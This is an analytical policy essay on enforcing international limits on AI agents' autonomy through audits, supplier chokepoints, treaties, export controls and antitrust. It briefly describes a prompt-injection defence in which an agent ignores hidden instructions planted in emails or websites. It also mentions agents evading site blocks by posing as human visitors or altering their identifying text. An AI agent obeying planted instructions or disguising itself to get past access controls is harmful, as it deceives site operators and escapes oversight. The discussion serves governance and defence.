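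Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to tell whether rivals are keeping to the same limit. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

The evaluators mainly study the companies that develop models, including the agents these companies run themselves. They would not notice a customer giving an agent a wider goal than the agreement allows unless they could also search the developer's logs, and those logs would not cover an agent running on the customer's own hardware.

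## Suppliers, access and penalties for AI agents

Auditors would miss many agents that exceed an agreed limit, so an agreement would need more than audits. It would be easier to keep if agents within the limit did nearly as well as those beyond it, or if suppliers could refuse to serve violators.

### What a bounded agent gives up

A limit only slightly reduces what an agent can do when the deployer can fix the steps of a task in advance. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested an agent that writes its plan from the user's request and does not change that plan because of anything it later reads in an email or on a website. It completed 77 per cent of a set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unrestricted agent. Some deployers would accept that loss even if no agreement required it, because the restriction also protects them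 from hidden instructions.

Giving an AI agent more freedom also gains little when a person has to check its work anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The cost of having a person approve an agent's actions depends on how urgent the work is. If an agent makes ten purchases a day and a person earning $30 an hour spends two minutes approving each, the approvals cost $10 a day. A company under cyberattack at midnight could lose far more by waiting for someone to approve its agent's response.

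A fixed limit on agents also makes deployers give up more useful work as agents improve, whereas the ozone treaty's limits became cheaper to meet as substitutes improved. METR measures the length of task that an agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) puts this length at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. A rule that limited agents to tasks of up to eight working hours would have taken almost no useful work away from deployers in March 2025. It would now exclude work that the best agents can often finish, and after another year at this rate they could handle tasks of about 270 hours.

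Developers can restrain the model itself instead. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of its progress. But a customer comparing the new model with an unrestrained rival would see only the lower score.

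These figures all measure success at tasks, but a deployer's loss also depends on how many customers would leave for a competitor whose agents do more.

### Few chipmakers, many copies of models

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of CFCs was. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

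Cloud computing is less concentrated, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 per cent of the world market in 2025, according to the market analyst Synergy Research Group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) identifies chokepoints in chip manufacturing, distribution and user access. Sellers could check who their customers are, and chips could require a licence to keep working, though the hardware for this is not ready. Such a licence would prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards, much like income tax that employers withhold from wages.

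Once a developer has published a model's parameters, the model is much harder to control than chips are. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded their proposed training limit by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the open-weight models and would restrict only further training of them. They would also not monitor groups of up to 16 leading chips; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An agent that needs eight chips would fall below that threshold.

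Open-weight models are some months behind the best models, which limits what a deployer gains by switching to one to avoid a provider's restrictions. Suppose the lag is six months and METR's trend applies to both kinds of model. When the best rented model can handle tasks of 27 hours, the best open-weight model can handle about 8.5. If providers enforced an eight-hour limit, a deployer would gain almost nothing by switching. Six months later, the best open-weight model could handle 27-hour tasks, and switching would be worthwhile. In this example, control over the leading models lets providers enforce a fixed limit for only a few months.

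The supply of new open-weight models depends on a small number of developers. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and the model led the open-weight field a month later, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Developers do not always publish their best work. Alibaba, for example, kept the parameters of its new flagship private. An agreement among a few companies or governments could stop future releases, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

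### When a website refuses an agent

Websites could act like ports and turn away unregistered agents. Amazon has been trying to turn away an agent that shops for its user and is built into Comet, a browser made by the American AI company Perplexity.

Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to use a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of the store, but an appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August.

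In the appeals court's decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, Perplexity's assistant. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's reading of the law could also have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and other civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading.

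The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that hacking law might still apply to an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the website directly. If later courts agree, websites could have the strongest legal grounds for excluding the most autonomous agents, which would help an agreement to limit those agents.

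The appeals court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month, Amazon took Perplexity back to court and blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Refusing ships at ports works when inspectors can identify a ship, when other ports also refuse it, and when the port is willing to lose the business. Amazon's case falls short on identification. Amazon and Perplexity even dispute whether Perplexity altered its assistant's identifying text after Amazon first managed to block it, which would be like repainting a ship's name. Amazon was willing to refuse access, but it also sells AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to exclude a rival's agent however tightly bounded that agent is. Refusing access only to competitors would do little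 to enforce restraint.

Other suppliers could refuse agents too, with different strengths and weaknesses.

| Who refuses | What the deployer loses | Main way around it | Refuser's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Rented computing | Another provider or private chips | Loses a customer |
| Model provider | A leading model | Another provider or an open-weight model | Loses a customer, but may avoid a scandal |
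| Payment network | Purchases by a registered agent | A person's card details | Loses fees, but may reduce fraud |
| Online platform | Sales or data on that platform | Posing as a human visitor | Loses sales, but may weaken a rival |

Payment networks and shops can do little about an agent that writes software or runs a company's internal planning, because it may never buy anything or visit a shop. Model and cloud providers can do more, but only if they act together.

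Suppose a deployer earns $100,000 a month with an agent on a leading model and would earn $70,000 with an open-weight one. If one provider refuses service, the deployer moves to another and loses almost nothing. If all the leading providers refuse for a year, the deployer loses $360,000. If ignoring the limit for a year brings in an extra $240,000, a shared ban deters the deployer only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds. As the open-weight model improves, the ban costs the deployer less and the required chance of discovery rises.

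### How a draft treaty treats outsiders

Governments could require suppliers to refuse. Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models, so it would not limit agents directly. An agreement on agents could still borrow its rules for countries that do not join.

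Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. They could normally sell chips to each other, but selling each other chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China. Otherwise a country might join, build up its factories and leave. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also end these rentals and block non-parties from using AI models over the internet.

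A member that wanted to leave this treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it left. It would therefore lose machines it had already paid for, in addition to the kind of future trade that a country leaving the ozone treaty would have lost. If the former member then worked towards a forbidden system, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it.

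Taiwan is an awkward case, as it was under the ozone treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules and inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material.

The threat to cut off outsiders' supply depends on both the United States and China joining. If both refuse to sell, an outsider has few other places to buy advanced chips or rent strong models. If China stays out, it can supply itself and perhaps others. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

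Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a less favourable situation in which the NATO countries and China sign an agreement to cap training, weaker states stay outside, and members cannot switch off each other's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends letting them leave with four months' notice, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. If an outsider began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

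The two notice periods reflect different views of whether members can hold outsiders back. A long notice period makes leaving less attractive but could keep members bound while an outsider catches up. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. So if the chip ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty worked, members would have much less need to leave quickly.

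### Banning the agent but not its work

A ban on access is feasible because the provider of a rented model can ask customers for their company registration and payment details, and close the accounts of those in non-party countries. Some customers would hide behind front companies, as trawler owners do, but the provider would still have those details to check.

A ban on goods and services made with an AI agent would be hard to enforce because the finished product may not show how it was made. The ozone treaty's parties gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs for the same reason. Customs officers would need the foreign firm's logs, but its government has not agreed to inspections.

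Large buyers could ask for proof of compliance instead, much as toothfish importers ask for catch documents. A bank could require its software supplier to use a registered model provider and keep logs for an auditor. This might work for a few large contracts, but it would be impractical for most trade because agents could be involved in supplying almost any good, for example by planning the delivery route for a crate of oranges.

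Because of this gap, firms that accepted limits on their agents would lack the protection that the CFC import ban gave members' firms, and would still compete with outsiders that had not. They would press their governments to relax the limits, and those governments would have less reason of their own to enforce them.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has already tested the controls that the United States began placing on chip exports to China in 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, some relabelled with the name of an invented company. Nvidia's chief executive,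 Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

If each agent needs eight chips, 140,000 chips could run 17,500 agents at once. A ban that stopped 90% of those chips would still let through enough to run 1,750 agents. Chip controls are therefore better suited to limiting large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one place, than to stopping a determined deployer from running a few agents.

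The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead, but we cannot tell from that figure how large the lead would have been without the controls. The controls have also given China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would weaken any later threat to cut off its supply.

US chip export controls are only a partial test of a trade ban like the ozone treaty's. A country could regain access to CFC trade by joining the treaty, but China cannot buy the restricted chips by promising to limit its AI, so the controls give it no reason to make that promise. The US government's willingness to refuse sales has also varied. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a fairly advanced chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

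### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord set out four voluntary steps for the companies, including strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to test those controls, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's reports.

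The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying the companies would be "policing each other". But a company that reports a rival has no agreed way to make that rival change its behavior. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

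The Associated Press notes that the companies had already taken some of these measures or promised to. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had changed anything, as Downs and colleagues warned about treaties that require little. No Chinese developer has signed, and the measures do not limit how much freedom a customer gives an agent. The accord leaves room for later laws, and regular audits could provide a record for lawmakers to use.

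### Sudden export controls

The US government had shown that it could do much more. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

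A single government removed two leading AI models from the market for 19 days, which it could do because the developer was within its jurisdiction. No international body in the four regimes acted so directly against a powerful member. The OPCW took four years after the Ltamenah attacks to suspend Syria's voting rights.

A penalty like this deters best when companies know what conduct will trigger it. In November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government with that much discretion could also spare a favoured company or punish a political opponent. A published limit and a right of appeal, such as athletes have, would make this power more useful for enforcing an agreement.

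### When restraint looks like a cartel

Companies that try to enforce restraint themselves risk breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

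Subscribers benefit when companies compete to improve a product, and a promise by rivals to hold back could reduce that competition. A joint refusal to supply a company that breaks the promise would probably attract even more suspicion, because the firms would be excluding a company that offered customers more. Yet refusal has little effect unless providers act together, because a deployer refused by one provider can switch to another.

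Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Governments could reduce the legal risk by setting the limit themselves. DuPont also wanted a public rule that bound all CFC producers, and got one without having to organise a cartel.

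### Punishing a leading company or state

A government that punishes its leading AI company may also hurt itself. The Associated Press reports that spending on data centres and equipment has sped up American growth and lifted the stock market. Sports federations hesitated to exclude Russia because they relied on its money, and a government may also hesitate when its economy or armed forces rely on a company's models. The June withdrawal shows that such dependence does not always prevent action, but the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

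Punishing a leading state would be harder still. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the Executive Council can require a violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions against it. But the council acts only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could block a finding against itself, much as Russia blocked action in the UN Security Council. Even a challenge inspection would need the council's consensus, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it.

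Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to watch each other with their own intelligence services and to act alone if necessary. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival has bombed its territory.

Another possibility is to let each side permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters, or to build chips that need regular approval from several countries. A state could then stop a violator without a vote or a military strike. But each state would have to trust the others not to use this power in an unrelated dispute, and no government has agreed to anything similar.

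### Higher stakes than CFCs

AI may be worth too much for these precedents to apply. A refrigerator maker who gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but a country that limited its agents might fall behind in research, industry and war. None of the four regimes made a great power give up anything it valued that highly. On this view, the ozone treaty is a poor model, and the Cold War races to build nuclear and chemical arsenals are a better guide.

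Scher and colleagues argue that a country that built superintelligence too early would endanger itself along with everyone else. In Gan's example, if leaders came to believe that this danger to their own country made advancing alone worse than joint restraint, neither side would want to advance as long as the other held back. Each would then mainly need reassurance that the other would hold back, as in Jervis's stag hunt. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

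This reply is much weaker for ordinary agents. A firm that lets an agent run for 80 hours instead of eight keeps all the profit and bears only a small part of any added risk, like a skipper who lands an extra tonne of fish. Even if fear of a common disaster persuaded governments to sign an agreement, it would not restrain the firm.

The concentration of suppliers helps more with such firms. Most deployers, and most countries, cannot make leading chips or models and would lose a lot if every supplier refused them. They are more like athletes and skippers, whom others can exclude, than like Russia. The United States and China differ because they are home to most of the suppliers. American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, but both places rely on the United States for defence and would be reluctant to cut it off.
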